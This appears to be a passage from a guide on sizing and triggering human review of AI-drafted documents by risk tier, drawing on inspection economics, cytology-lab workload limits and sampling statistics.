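To decide whether to hire, the office needs to compare the cost of review with the cost of harm. Suppose a unit of harm costs £100 and a reviewer costs £50 an hour. An hour of review then prevents £320 of harm in the high tier, £72 in the medium tier and £19 in the low tier. The office should hire only enough people to read all the medium-risk documents, which takes another 425 hours a month. It should read only a small sample of the low tier, even if it can afford more, because review there costs more than the harm it prevents.

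This is close to a rule that the quality expert W. Edwards Deming proposed for factories in 1986. As Baudin (2017) explains, Deming set a threshold by dividing the cost of inspecting an item by the cost of accepting a defective one. If the share of defective items is above that threshold, the factory should inspect everything, and otherwise nothing. For the low tier, the threshold is about 4%, or 5% if reviewers catch 80% of errors. The actual error rate is 2%, so under Deming's rule the office would stop sampling this tier, but then it wouldn't know if the rate had risen above the threshold.

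Hiring more reviewers helps less when the volume of work keeps growing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a report that AI agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 code changes a week. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them would take over 430 hours a week. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, calculates that if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years. At that rate, the high tier in the example would fill all 400 hours by itself after 2.6 years.

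Naito proposes limiting how much work reviewers take on. The institution would use its own records to find the workload at which error rates start to rise, and set the limit below that. The proposal is untested and is meant for patent offices and courts, where anyone can submit work. An office that orders its own drafts can more easily limit the work by ordering fewer. The SRA similarly expects law firms to cut back if they can't supervise their high-risk files.

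Laboratories that read cervical smears already have such a limit. US federal regulations (eCFR) prohibit anyone from examining more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and laboratories must not treat that maximum as a target. A supervisor sets a personal limit for each screener based on the screener's results and reassesses it at least every six months. Proposed revisions to New York's standards (Wadsworth Center, 2026) include a limit of 80 gynecologic slides.

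If nobody available can check a kind of work, *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, recommends not delegating it at that level. In the example, the office could pay up to £320 an hour for a specialist who catches 80% of the errors in the technical documents. If it can't find one, it should stop using AI for those documents. If nobody on the staff can do them properly either, it should turn the work down.

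Delegating less may also save time on work that reviewers do understand. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports on an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinics. The AI-drafted replies often missed clinical context, and correcting them could add to doctors' work.

### Records and triggers

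For every document, the office should record its tier, the model version and instructions that produced it, and whether reviewers read it. If they did, the office should also record whether they chose it at random, who reviewed it, how long the review took and what they found. It should add complaints and other later outcomes to the same record.

Smear laboratories keep similar records of each person's slides and hours. If a control test fails, the federal rules also require the laboratory to re-examine all patient results since the last acceptable run. The office could do the same after a bad sample, but only if it knows which documents came from which version.

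The office should decide in advance which results will change the level of review.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Ten or more errors in the low-risk sample | Double the next sample and look for a shared cause |
| More than 18 errors in that sample | Move hours from the medium tier to the low tier |
| A sampled document in the wrong tier | Find and regrade all documents of that kind |
| No more than one error found in the high tier in a month | Test the reviewers with planted errors |
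| Reviewers catch 12 or fewer of 20 planted high-risk errors | Bring in a specialist or stop delegating the work |
| A new model version | Check random samples from every tier |
| No errors found in 415 high-risk documents in a row | Consider reading only a sample |

If reviewers caught 80% of errors, the chance of their finding at most one error in the high tier in a month would be about 1%. If they caught only 20%, this would happen in about half of all months. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors have a 3% chance of failing the test with 20 planted errors, while those who catch half have an 87% chance. If each planted error needs an extra document and the office runs the test every three months, the test takes an average of about seven hours a month.

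The figure of 415 comes from the sampling formula, assuming reviewers catch 80% of errors. Finding no errors in 415 documents in a row, a little over two months' work, rules out an error rate of 0.9% or more with 95% confidence. Below that rate, an hour of review prevents less harm in the high tier than in the medium tier. The office should still read every document whose mistakes it couldn't undo.
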